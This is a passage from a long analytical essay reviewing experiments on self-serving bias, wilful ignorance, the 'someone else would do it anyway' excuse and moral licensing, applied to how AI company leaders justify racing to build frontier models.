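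Stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to settle, so a link between optimism and failed bargaining does not show that one causes the other. An earlier experiment by the same team with Colin Camerer addressed this problem by varying when participants learned which side they were on, as Autor (2006) explains in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Some participants learned their side before reading the case, while others read it and guessed the award first, then learned their side just before negotiating. Everyone bargained under the same rules. In the published results from 1995, 28% of the pairs who knew their sides from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others.

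This suggests that an interest biases people mostly while they take in the evidence. Autor describes the researchers' hypothesis that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. If that is right, an AI executive's view of racing is more trustworthy when they worked it out before they had a company to run.

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles in advance again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, gave most credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful because its results point in the same direction as the original, but that seems generous. The bias probably exists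 in this setting, but the original estimates of its size should not be applied to other settings.

The researchers also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) likewise traces the bias to selective evaluation of information. But participants in the original experiment rated the importance of 16 arguments, eight for each side, only after the negotiation. Their ratings could partly reflect how the bargaining went, so the mechanism is less certain than the result of the randomised comparison.

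The participants apparently did not realize they were biased. When Babcock and colleagues told people about the bias in an earlier experiment, it did not shrink. Those participants expected the other party to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting in 2023 that its own work might bias it, but this evidence suggests that such an admission does little by itself to correct the bias.

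### Ambiguity and risk as excuses

If people need a plausible case for what they want to believe, their interests should influence their beliefs more when a situation is harder to interpret. Thompson and Loewenstein tested this in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), using simulated labour negotiations in which failure to agree led to a costly strike. Negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and pairs whose ideas were further apart had longer strikes. More complex situations increased the bias, but bargaining brought the two sides' views of fairness closer together.

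*Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior* (Haisley and Weber, 2010) isolated the effect of ambiguity more cleanly. Participants chose between a fair division of money and one that paid them more but left a stranger with a lottery ticket. Some participants knew the lottery's odds and others didn't. Participants chose the selfish division more often when the odds were unknown, and they were more optimistic about what the stranger would get. People usually dislike unknown odds when their own money is at stake, so participants who treated the stranger's money the same way would have been more reluctant to choose the selfish division. The effect of unknown odds mostly disappeared when participants had already faced their own dislike of ambiguity in a setting where they gained nothing by hiding it.

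People can also use ordinary risk as an excuse for selfishness. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* (2016), Exley had participants value lotteries that paid either themselves or a charity. When a choice involved only their own money or only the charity's, they treated the two kinds of risk about equally. When they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity, they treated the risk that the charity would get nothing as a strong reason to keep the money, while a similar risk to their own payment bothered them less than before. Their general attitude to risk cannot explain this, because Exley had measured that attitude in the choices that involved no conflict.

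The benefits of racing and of restraint are both uncertain. A company is behaving like Exley's participants if it dismisses the gains from a slowdown as speculative but accepts an equally speculative forecast of what it would do with a lead. It might have good reasons for the difference, such as that a lead depends partly on its own choices while a slowdown depends on other people's. To show bias, a critic would need to find two claims with similar support that the company treats differently.

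### Choosing not to find out

People can also protect a comfortable belief by not asking a question. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied this by having participants choose between $6 (option A) and $5 (option B) for themselves. In one version, another player got $1 from A and $5 from B. When participants could see these payments, 74% chose B, giving up a dollar so that the other player would receive four more.

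Other participants faced the same choice without knowing whether A or B was better for the other player. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not. Among participants whose interests conflicted with the other player's, whether or not they clicked, the generous share fell to 37%. The "wiggle room" in the title is the freedom to act selfishly without being certain that one is.

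Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had participants open one of two folders, labelled to reveal the other player's payments or not to reveal them, so that no one could stay ignorant just by doing nothing or to avoid the effort of a click. They also paid participants in a way that kept even the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. Slightly more than half of the participants opened the folder that kept them ignorant. Generous choices fell from 78% to 22%, although these percentages are rough because only 27 people made decisions.

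*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) later combined the results of many such experiments, covering 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Letting people avoid the information reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points compared with giving it to them. The original drop, from 74% to 37%, was more than twice as large, so the combined results support the basic finding much better than the original estimate of its size.

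Why people avoid the information is less clear. Some may be protecting their image of themselves as decent, while others may be confused, inattentive or in a hurry. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated these explanations by having some participants choose between payments to two strangers, with nothing to gain themselves. These participants had no selfish choice to excuse, but many still did not look. Across four studies with 4,626 participants, image concerns explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance.

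A company that has never estimated how much its releases speed up its rivals may be avoiding an unwelcome answer, but it may equally have been busy or found the estimate too hard. The missing estimate therefore doesn't establish a motive. Whatever the reason, the company is deciding without the estimate, so outsiders can reasonably ask for one without accusing anyone of self-deception.

Small details of the setting can greatly change how many people avoid information. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 published articles in which 16% to 73% of participants stayed ignorant. Fewer people stay ignorant when the information appears by default, and in one experiment, moving the choice to look onto a separate screen substantially reduced avoidance. Pilot studies found that minor changes in wording could have large effects. Some researchers found no effect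 at all in Norwegian samples, in decisions about donations, and in settings that relied on trust. Others found mixed results when they tested whether eating meat leads people to avoid information about its harms.

Some of this evidence still suggests that people have a motive to stay ignorant. Grossman and Hua note that people who are uninformed by default readily choose to learn more when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice. They also cite an experiment in which staying ignorant protected people from blame. That protection gives a company's leaders a practical reason not to know something, even if they feel no need to deceive themselves.

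### Forgetting bad news

People can learn an unwelcome fact and later forget it. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020), Zimmermann gave participants an intelligence test and then told them how they had done against a few randomly chosen members of their group. At first, both good and bad news changed participants' estimates of their rank. A month later, the good news still had its effect, but much of the effect of the bad news had gone, and participants who had received bad news were worse at recalling their feedback than those who had received good news. Paying participants to be accurate reduced the bias, which suggests that they had not lost the unwelcome memory altogether and could recall more of it when they had a reason to try.

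Researchers disagree about whether a similar bias affects how people first react to news. *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (Coutts, 2019) found no tendency to give good news more weight, even when participants had a financial stake in the answer. The two results are compatible, since someone can weigh news fairly at first and forget it selectively later. But they are evidence against the simple view that people ignore whatever they dislike.

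The head of the imagined AI company may therefore have taken the investor's doubled spending seriously when she heard of it. A year later, when she prepares a speech on why the company's work makes the world safer, she has less reason to recall that spending than to recall the rivals' models.

### Persuading oneself while persuading others

Debating competitions are a natural setting for testing whether making a case changes the speaker's own mind, because the organisers assign sides by lot. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced student debaters at international competitions, who learned their side shortly before they had to speak. The researchers then asked them factual questions, paying for accurate answers, and measured their attitudes partly by how they divided money between charities.

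Before the debate began, debaters had already come to favour the side they were randomly assigned. They judged the facts as more favourable to it, sympathised more with its cause, and were more confident that it was the stronger side. The debate did not bring the two sides' views back together, although both had just heard capable opponents argue the opposite case. This suggests that hearing good counterarguments does not cure the bias, since debaters should be among the people most likely to respond to them.

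Law students behaved similarly when Eigen and Listokin randomly assigned them sides in moot court competitions, where students argue an invented appeal. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions, the students came to think that both the evidence and the moral value of their arguments strongly favored their assigned side.

Taking on a role seems to shift people's judgment even when they can no longer affect the outcome. In an experiment reported in *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2012), participants took on a role in a legal case after hearing that the judge had already decided it. Their own verdicts still leaned towards their role, and their reading of the evidence shifted to fit. Looking at a case from one side may direct people's attention to that side's strengths, whether or not they care about the result. An AI executive who gave away all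 their shares would still have the job of making the company's case, and might keep much of their bias.

### Thinking badly of rivals

The argument that someone less careful would otherwise lead holds only if rivals are reckless, so anyone who wants to race benefits from believing that they are. Thinking badly of others can also be convenient in much smaller matters. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) studied this with a "corruption game." One player divides tokens between the two players. The other can accept a side payment in return for a worse exchange rate on the tokens, which leaves less money to share. The researchers let some of the players dividing the tokens take a large share of the other player's, and let others take only a few.

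Players who could take more took more. They were also more likely to believe that the other player would accept the side payment, and they gave higher estimates of the share of people who behave this way, even though the amount they could take was no evidence about anyone else's honesty. Players with more to gain from taking probably had a stronger motive to believe that the other player deserved it.

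A later experiment found no such effect in a game that looks more like the AI race. In *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2020) let players take money from an opponent to stop the opponent from harming them later. A player who wanted the money could justify taking it by assuming the opponent was hostile. The researchers found no difference between the players' beliefs and those of third parties who had nothing to gain. So people do not always think worse of an opponent when doing so would justify a pre-emptive move that benefits them.

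These results don't show whether AI leaders misjudge each other. Karnofsky's position might bias his view that many rivals don't share his worries, or a neutral observer with his contacts might reach the same conclusion. A mistake here would be unusually harmful, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model too little trust between firms can produce the race that each of them fears. The lawsuit experiments also suggest how distrust could persist on both sides. If each company expects the others to reason in self-serving ways but thinks itself immune, it will discount its rivals' safety promises and see no reason for anyone to discount its own.

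### How well the experiments fit AI leaders

Whether a company's participation makes the world safer is a very ambiguous question. Whether advanced AI is dangerous is somewhat easier to argue about with evidence, and many people inside the companies, such as Hubinger, accept conclusions on that question that they have reason to resist. This fits Kunda's account, in which people give up beliefs they cannot defend. If interests distort these leaders' views, they are therefore more likely to distort views about their own company's contribution than views about the danger. But warnings of danger can also help a company, because investors can take them as a sign that the technology is powerful.

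AI lab leaders will get feedback on their reasoning late, if at all. Babcock and colleagues doubt that even litigants learn from experience, because to do so they would have to go to trial repeatedly, get worse results than they expected, and blame their own judgment instead of the judge. An AI company cannot test its main claim even once. If nothing terrible happens, its leaders can credit their own care, and if a smaller accident happens, they can credit their care for keeping it from becoming a larger one.

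AI leaders also spend much of their time persuading people. They have often spent years explaining the mission to recruits, investors, journalists and legislators. The debaters changed their views after only briefly preparing to argue a side they had not chosen. When Amodei has recruits explain their choice to the companies they turned down, he also gives them practice arguing that they chose well.

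The experiments are a poor match in other respects. Most of the participants were students, and executives might reason better, or at least have colleagues who correct them. But the limited evidence on experienced people suggests that they are biased too. *More Than a Feelin'* reports that psychological experts gave criminal defendants higher risk scores when they believed that the prosecution, rather than the defence, had hired them, even though the facts were the same. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes*, only participants with long experience in their assigned role were over-optimistic. Babcock and Loewenstein also found self-serving ideas of fairness among the teachers' unions and school boards that negotiate pay in Pennsylvania. Autor points out that this study was not an experiment, and that the negotiators may have been speaking strategically instead of saying what they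 believed.

The stakes were also tiny in the 1995 lawsuit experiment, where $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar and an accurate guess earned another dollar. An AI executive may have billions of dollars that depend on one answer, which should make the executive want that answer more. But the same executive could die in the catastrophe if the answer is wrong, which is a much stronger reason to be accurate than the experiment offered. In many experiments Kunda reviews, people who wanted to be accurate thought more carefully and showed less bias. In others, trying harder did not help, apparently because people knew no better way to reason. Larger stakes could therefore increase or reduce the bias.

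None of these experiments involved AI company staff or shareholders. Some AI leaders may have believed that careful people should be at the frontier before they had any financial interest in it. For those leaders, the experiments are more relevant to whether they would change their belief now than to how they formed it.

Most of these experiments also lasted only about an hour, and Zimmermann's ran for a month, while Anthropic has publicly argued for building frontier models since at least 2023. Years of repetition could entrench a belief far more deeply than a single laboratory session, but they also leave time for events to contradict it and for colleagues to resign over it.

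## The excuse that someone else would do it anyway

An AI company that thinks its rivals are reckless can also conclude that holding back would achieve nothing, because one of them would build the same model anyway. This replacement excuse is the starting point for the argument that a less careful company would lead if this one held back.

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) tests the excuse on a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. If this excuses him, it also seems to excuse hired killers and people who run gas chambers, since someone will always be willing to do those jobs.

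Glover still takes the excuse seriously because he judges acts by their consequences. He rejects the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because a full description of the scientist's choice includes the fact that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. If everyone in exactly that position took the job, the outcome would be the same as if they had all refused. Ignoring what others will do can also be disastrous, as when a country disarms alone and its enemies destroy it.

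Glover argues that the outcome is rarely the same once all the side effects are counted. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for useful research that the other applicants might not have done. His refusal may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job while believing that nobody should do it, the bad faith may spread to the rest of his life. Some effects also reinforce themselves, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. Glover calls these spirals. But he admits that side effects do not always favour refusing, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to accept.

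Some people think that one should refuse to take part in evil even when refusing changes nothing. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may rule the world, but not through him. Under this principle, the replacement excuse fails even if someone else really would do the work. Glover objects that refusing in order to stay innocent may harm other people. AI leaders defend their work by its results, so it is fair to apply Glover's test and ask about all the results.

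### A true claim and a cover story

The excuse can be true and still be a rationalization. A company may be right that a rival would release a dangerous model if the company didn't. But if the company would release its own model even after the rival dropped out, the rival isn't its real reason for doing so.

In 2016, when members of Parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the British politician Boris Johnson replied that other Western countries would happily supply the arms "with nothing like the same compunctions" (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*). AI companies make the same argument about less careful rivals. Johnson may have been right about the other countries. To tell if this was his reason, we would need to know whether he would have supported suspending sales if no other country could have replaced Britain.

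### What people do when others could replace them

The best-known experiment in this area, from Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), is often cited as evidence that markets corrupt people. Participants could accept money in return for the death of a healthy young mouse. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone would accept €10 or less. When a seller and a buyer instead bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse lived if they made no deal, 72% of the 36 sellers were willing to trade.

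Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, object that people who decided alone in Falk and Szech's experiment chose once, while the traders had ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller would accept in any round, so sellers had ten chances to give in. Bartling and colleagues varied the market and the repetition separately, with a donation for a leprosy patient's surgery at stake instead of a mouse's life. They reproduced the original difference but found that repetition, not the market, caused it.

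The two-person market is also a poor test of the replacement excuse. Either trader could save the mouse by refusing, so neither could truthfully say that someone else would have made the deal.

Falk, Neuber and Szech designed a better test. In their experiment, 124 people each chose between €10 and the life of one mouse. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Anyone who agreed to the killing got €10, and a single agreement was enough to kill all eight mice, which happened in every group. Of the people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups.

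One person's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Refusing is therefore worth it only if the chance of that happening, multiplied by the value in euros that the person places on the eight lives, is more than €10. Someone who is certain that the others will refuse does so too if the mice are worth more than €10 to them. Someone who sees only a 10% chance of that refuses only if the mice are worth more than €100. The participants behaved roughly like this, since those who thought they were less likely to be decisive took the money more often. But about 18% of those who were sure that refusing would not help refused anyway.

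The researchers estimated from these choices that only about 9% of participants would have agreed to kill eight mice if deciding alone. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people's values vary, but it suggests that a group can produce an outcome that very few of its members would choose on their own.

The same thing happened when the choice was between €10 for oneself and €15 for children with cancer. Among people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% in groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. The selfish share rose by another 12.5 percentage points when the groups learned that they had lost the donation and chose again, but it barely changed among people who decided alone twice. In a version where group members chose in turn and could see earlier choices, almost everyone took the money once somebody else had.

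Participants' beliefs about each other did not seem to be self-serving, because observers with nothing to gain gave similar estimates of how likely a participant was to be decisive. Both groups overestimated that likelihood, so the excuse was even truer than participants thought. But it was true only because other people were acting on it or were selfish to begin with. AI companies could be in the same position. Each could be right that its rivals would go ahead anyway, while those rivals go ahead partly because they expect the same of it.

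### Whether a clear norm stops people

If people use the excuse mainly where right and wrong are unclear, a strong norm against an act might stop them from using it. Bartling and Özdemir tested this in a working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017). They found that people did not use the excuse when a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but became more selfish when there was no such norm and someone else could take their place. In the more cautious published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) write only that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

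A later experiment gives less reason for hope, because it found that people were less likely to act on their moral views when others could replace them. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets with five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In two markets, each person could make only a few trades, so refusing to trade could prevent some of the harm. In another, anyone could make all the trades, so others could replace a person who refused. There, 83% of participants tried to make trades that gave the two sides tiny gains to share, compared with 16% and 32% in the two markets with limits, even though participants considered this trading about equally inappropriate in all the markets.

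A few unusually selfish traders could have done most of the damage, so Ziegler and colleagues also grouped people with similar, middling moral preferences and told them about the grouping. These people traded just as much. The researchers then showed some participants data from a session where many people had traded, and others data from a session where few had. Those who saw heavy trading traded more, which is good evidence that expecting to be replaced makes people more willing to trade.

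People may also value the excuse for its own sake. In an earlier paper, *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2016) let participants make their own choice less likely to decide whether mice died. According to Ziegler and colleagues, almost a third paid to do so. Someone who cared only about the money would have no reason to pay.

Reading the excuse can make people more likely to act on it. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 2,414 Germans. One question asked them to choose between a flight and a more expensive train ride from Munich to Paris. The journeys were imaginary, but the choice had real consequences for some participants. The researchers paid them the €25 saved if they chose the flight, or donated to cut carbon emissions if they chose the train. Participants who read that the flight would take off anyway,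 and that someone else might take it if they did not, chose it 5.5 percentage points more often than a control group. The excuse had this effect even though it was false about the only real consequence of the choice, since nobody else could have made the donation in a participant's place. The preliminary results show a similar but statistically weaker effect for a cheap T-shirt and no clear effect for imported apples.

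Outsiders also partly accept the excuse. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) found in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* that people punish someone less for causing a death with others than for causing one alone, because they see each member of the group as less responsible.

The studies disagree about norms, but even the more hopeful result would not help much with AI, because there is no settled norm against building frontier models and many people admire the companies that build them.

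### How AI companies differ from the people in the experiments

The people in the mouse groups were anonymous and chose at the same moment, so none of them could influence the others. The few large companies that build frontier AI, by contrast, watch each other closely. Glover noted that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, even if an ordinary scientist's would not. OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like Russell. If one of them refused to build a dangerous model and explained why, regulators, investors and its rivals' employees would notice. Glover thought that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", so a refusal might also make it easier for some employees at other companies to object.

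A company can also affect how fast its rivals develop AI. If the race model that UChicago Harris describes is right, a company that enters the race makes the others less careful, and so helps create the reckless rivals it later cites to justify racing.

The harm in the mouse experiment was also all or nothing, since a second agreement to kill did no further damage. Speeding up AI does harm by degrees, so small contributions add up. Glover illustrates this with 100 bandits who each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No villager would notice losing one bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. If several AI companies each take a month from the time available for safety research, researchers lose several months, and each company is responsible for its own part.

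In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the signatories said no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". That may well be true, but a company that slowed down alone could lose its customers and still give the world a few more months. Evidence that a company would lose by slowing down is therefore not enough to establish that slowing down would make no difference to the world.

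Individual employees are probably easier to replace than companies. An engineer who turns down a job at OpenAI may delay its next model very little if the next applicant is almost as good. But then the engineer can't expect to do much good by taking the job either, unless they would act differently from that applicant. Companies have the same problem when they claim that a rival would do the same harm in their place but less good. This can be true if the rival would be just as fast and less careful, but the company then needs evidence about both the rival's speed and its care.

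### A replacement that arrives a year late

Suppose a company could finish a dangerous model now. If it declines, there is an 80% chance that an equally careful rival will build a similar model a year later, and a 20% chance that nobody ever will. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the company builds it now, and that another year of safety research would reduce that to 7%. These numbers are made up.

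| What happens | Chance that someone builds the model | Risk if they do | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company builds it now | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| The company declines, and any rival is equally careful | 80% | 7% | 5.6% |
| The company declines, and any rival is much less careful | 80% | 13% | 10.4% |

An executive could say that someone else would almost certainly build the model anyway, and would be right 80% of the time. Declining would still lower the 10% risk by 4.4 percentage points if the rival were equally careful. Two of those points come from the 20% chance that nobody would replace the company, and the other 2.4 come from the year of delay when a rival does build the model. An executive who only multiplied the 10% risk by the 20% chance would count the 2 points and miss more than half of the benefit, which comes from the cases where the excuse is true.

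Building now is still safer if the rival is careless enough that its model would carry a risk above 12.5%, since 80% of 12.5% is 10%. The rival's model, even after another year of safety research, would have to be riskier than the company's model is now. That is possible, but it is a much stronger claim than "someone else would do it anyway". A company might also argue that a year's delay would postpone medical advances and other benefits, but it would then have to weigh those benefits against the added risk and could no longer say that its choice made no difference.

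### What would show that a company is replaceable

The most direct evidence comes from cases where a company holds back. Other companies narrowed the gap while Anthropic held back the first Claude, which supports the excuse, but they needed time to do it. More recently, Axios reported that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training. If rivals kept to their schedules and took OpenAI's customers during such a pause, that would be evidence that OpenAI is replaceable. But a short pause gives rivals little time to respond, and the same attack might have made them more cautious.

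How long rivals take to match a company's advance is easier to measure, but it can be misleading. A rival may match a new model within three months because it copied the leader's methods, or because the leader's success persuaded investors to fund it. In either case, the rival would have taken longer without the leader. Internal training records could provide better evidence if they showed that the rival was already training a similar model before the leader announced its own.

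How much a company's hiring speeds up the field depends partly on where people go when they turn the company down. Anthropic's hiring adds little speed if most of the researchers who reject its offers do capabilities work at OpenAI or Google instead, but more if many of them stay in universities or work in finance. The companies could find out by following up with people who declined, and by checking how long important jobs stay empty and how much projects slow down in the meantime.

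Investors' behaviour could be informative in the same way. When a company has more willing investors than it needs, those it turns away may fund a rival or buy something unrelated to AI. If nearly all of that money goes to rivals, the company's own fundraising probably doesn't speed up the field much. But a successful new AI company speeds up the whole race if it attracts money that would otherwise have gone into property or government bonds.

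## Whether good deeds license later bad ones

Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for behaving worse after a good deed than one would have without it. Applied to AI, the hypothesis is that publishing safety research makes a company's leaders, or its audience, more comfortable with risky acceleration.

For example, suppose a company publishes a widely praised study on detecting deception by AI models. A month later, its leaders must decide whether to release a new model before the safety staff have finished testing it. Releasing it early would be a case of licensing if they would have waited had the study never appeared, but not if they would have released it early anyway. Licensing also differs from justifying harm by the cause it is said to serve, because the leaders need not think that the early release helps safety.

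*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways good deeds could license later bad ones. In the first, a good deed earns people moral credits by raising their opinion of themselves above the level at which they feel comfortably moral, so they can then do something bad without feeling immoral. The leaders would know that the early release is questionable but feel that they have done enough good to make up for it. In the second, a good deed provides moral credentials, or evidence of good character that changes how people interpret the next act. The leaders would reason that people who care so much about safety wouldn't release a dangerous model, so the release must be reasonable.

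Under the credits account, a good deed in one area can license a bad one in another, so donating to a hospital could license releasing an AI model early. Credentials excuse only related acts that are ambiguous enough to have an innocent interpretation. Some theorists add that credits will not excuse an obvious wrong in the same area as the good deed, because that would look hypocritical. An early release is ambiguous and closely related to safety research, so the credentials account seems to fit AI companies better.

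Audiences can also excuse bad behavior by people with a good record. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes earlier findings that people condemn a hit-and-run driver less if the driver has helped the homeless, and that employees put up with more abuse from a boss who has behaved morally before. Amodei's race to the top relies on recruits, customers and journalists rewarding careful companies, and the same people might look less closely at those companies' next releases. A company that found flaws in its earlier models is more likely to find them in the next one, so some of this trust is reasonable, and it becomes a mistake only when the audience gives the record more weight than it deserves.

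### The original experiments

Research on moral credentials began with three experiments on Princeton students, reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In the first, some students judged five sexist statements about "most women", such as that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. All then imagined hiring a sales representative for a cement company and rated whether the job suited one gender better on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant gender made no difference and higher scores favoured a man. Men who had judged the "most women" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who had judged the "some women" statements. Women showed no such effect, which the researchers had not expected.

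In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best, and the researchers varied whether that applicant was a white woman, a black man or a white man. The students then considered a second job, either the one at the cement company or one in a police force with racist officers. Students who had been able to pick the woman or the black man leaned further towards a white man for the second job (4.8, compared with 4.4). Picking the best applicant had required no sacrifice and was little evidence that they were unprejudiced. Monin and Miller compare this to treating "a molehill's worth of goodwill" as a mountain of virtue. A company might similarly give itself too much credit for safety research that it would have done anyway to improve its products.

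The third experiment tested whether credentials work by protecting people's reputation or their self-image. Some students made the second choice for a different experimenter, who they believed knew nothing about their first choice. They favoured a white candidate about as much (4.8) as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). This suggests that credentials work by protecting self-image. But only 30 students took part, about ten in each group. With groups that small, a difference must be about 0.9 standard deviations or more to be statistically significant, which is far larger than most effects in this field.

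Monin and Miller think that credentials make people more comfortable acting on views they already hold, rather than giving them new ones. Some of the students may have already thought that the cement job suited a man better. Similarly, a good safety record might make an executive more willing to say publicly that faster development is safer, which they may sincerely and even correctly believe. Evidence of licensing alone would therefore not show that the later act was wrong.

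### How the estimates changed

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.31. That would mean that the average person who has just done a good deed then behaves worse than about 62% of people who haven't. However, the published studies showed larger effects than the unpublished ones, which is a sign of publication bias. The studies were also small, with 81 participants on average. A study of that size with two equal groups has a little over one chance in four of detecting a true effect of 0.31.

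Kuper and Bott (2019) reanalysed the data from a slightly larger meta-analysis in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* They first corrected errors, including an effect of about 0.5 that the earlier researchers had entered twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. This left 76 effects with an average of 0.27. They then corrected for publication bias using two methods, which gave quite different results.

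The first method assumes that publication bias inflates the results of small studies more than those of large ones. It fits a line relating the studies' results to their precision, and extends it to an imaginary study with no sampling error. This gave an estimate of −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The second method estimates how much more likely studies are to be published if they reach statistical significance, and adjusts for the unpublished ones. It gave an estimate of 0.18.

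Both methods can go wrong. The first corrects too much if researchers rightly expected large effects in some settings and chose small samples for that reason. The second depends on the cutoff for a successful result, and some licensing researchers had counted results that fell just short of the usual one. When Kuper and Bott adjusted the cutoff to allow for this, the second estimate also fell to about 0.05 or less, although they had not planned this analysis in advance. The margins of error of the two original estimates overlap between 0.06 and 0.16. A 3,134-participant replication of Monin and Miller's work found an effect of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. An average effect of around 0.1 would fit all this evidence fairly well.

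An average can hide large differences between situations, so Ferguson and colleagues looked for conditions in which licensing reliably occurs. They also objected that the earlier meta-analyses included only studies whose authors predicted licensing. This left out many experiments with the same design in which one good deed tends to lead to another, a pattern psychologists call moral consistency. The best-known examples come from research on the "foot in the door" technique, where people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later.

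Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing, with an effect size of 0.25, only when the second act was something bad, such as cheating, and not when it was a failure to do good, such as giving less to charity. The opposite effect, consistency, was reliable only in the foot-in-the-door studies that asked people to help others, where the effect size was 0.44. The researchers say that current theories cannot readily explain this pattern.

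A meta-analysis can only combine the studies that can be found, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) ran new ones in *Moral Licensing*. They started with 224 articles, identified about 110 experiments that they could repeat online, and chose from these at random. They preregistered each replication and used 2.5 times as many participants as the original. Of the original findings, 73% showed licensing, 4% showed consistency and 24% showed neither. Of the 25 replication findings, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither.

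The replications found licensing twice, and one of those results was only marginally significant. Even if good deeds had no effect on later behaviour in any of these experiments, chance would produce about one significant result in 25, so these two results are very weak evidence for licensing. The five results in favour of consistency are harder to explain by chance.

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, argued that licensing depends on whether anyone is watching. They pooled 115 experiments involving 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.51 when someone was observing the participants and −0.01 when nobody was. The data from the observed experiments were about nine times more probable if licensing exists than if it doesn't, while the data from the unobserved experiments were about nine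 times more probable if it doesn't exist than if it does.

### Why the results disagree

Selective publication of small studies probably explains most of the drop from the first estimate. Donnelly and colleagues calculated that the typical original study had about a 59% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported, and an 11% chance of detecting one as large as the replication found. With chances like these, many of the original studies should have failed to detect licensing, yet almost three-quarters reported it.

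Some of the remaining disagreement comes from combining very different experiments. Researchers' examples of good deeds include hiring a black applicant, recalling a kind act, buying an environmentally friendly product and imagining volunteer work. Their examples of the bad behaviour that follows include racial bias, tax evasion and buying luxuries. A single effect size is unlikely to describe all of these.

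Sorting the experiments by the type of second act makes their results look less contradictory. In the replications, the two licensing results involved dishonest reporting of income and other immoral acts, while the five consistency results involved charity and the environment. This matches Ferguson and colleagues' finding that licensing appears when people have a chance to do something bad, but two results are too few to confirm the pattern.

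Observation could explain more. People usually take part in online studies alone, and Rotella and colleagues think this is why many online replications failed. Donnelly and colleagues ran all their replications online, which they acknowledge is a limitation. But they chose experiments that could run online, so many of the originals probably did not depend on an observer either. Yet most of those originals found licensing. Monin and Miller's first two experiments used anonymous written answers. Either those early results were partly luck, or observation is not the whole explanation.

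The comparison between observed and unobserved experiments also lacks random assignment. Researchers who watch their participants may differ from those who don't in the good deeds they choose, the behaviour they measure and the number of people they recruit. Two studies that varied privacy directly reached opposite conclusions. According to Ferguson and colleagues, one found licensing only when both acts were public, and the other found it only when the second act was private. The second study is the source of the marginally significant licensing result in Donnelly and colleagues' replications. The estimate of 0.51 is therefore promising but needs testing in a large preregistered experiment that randomly assigns people to be alone or with an observer.

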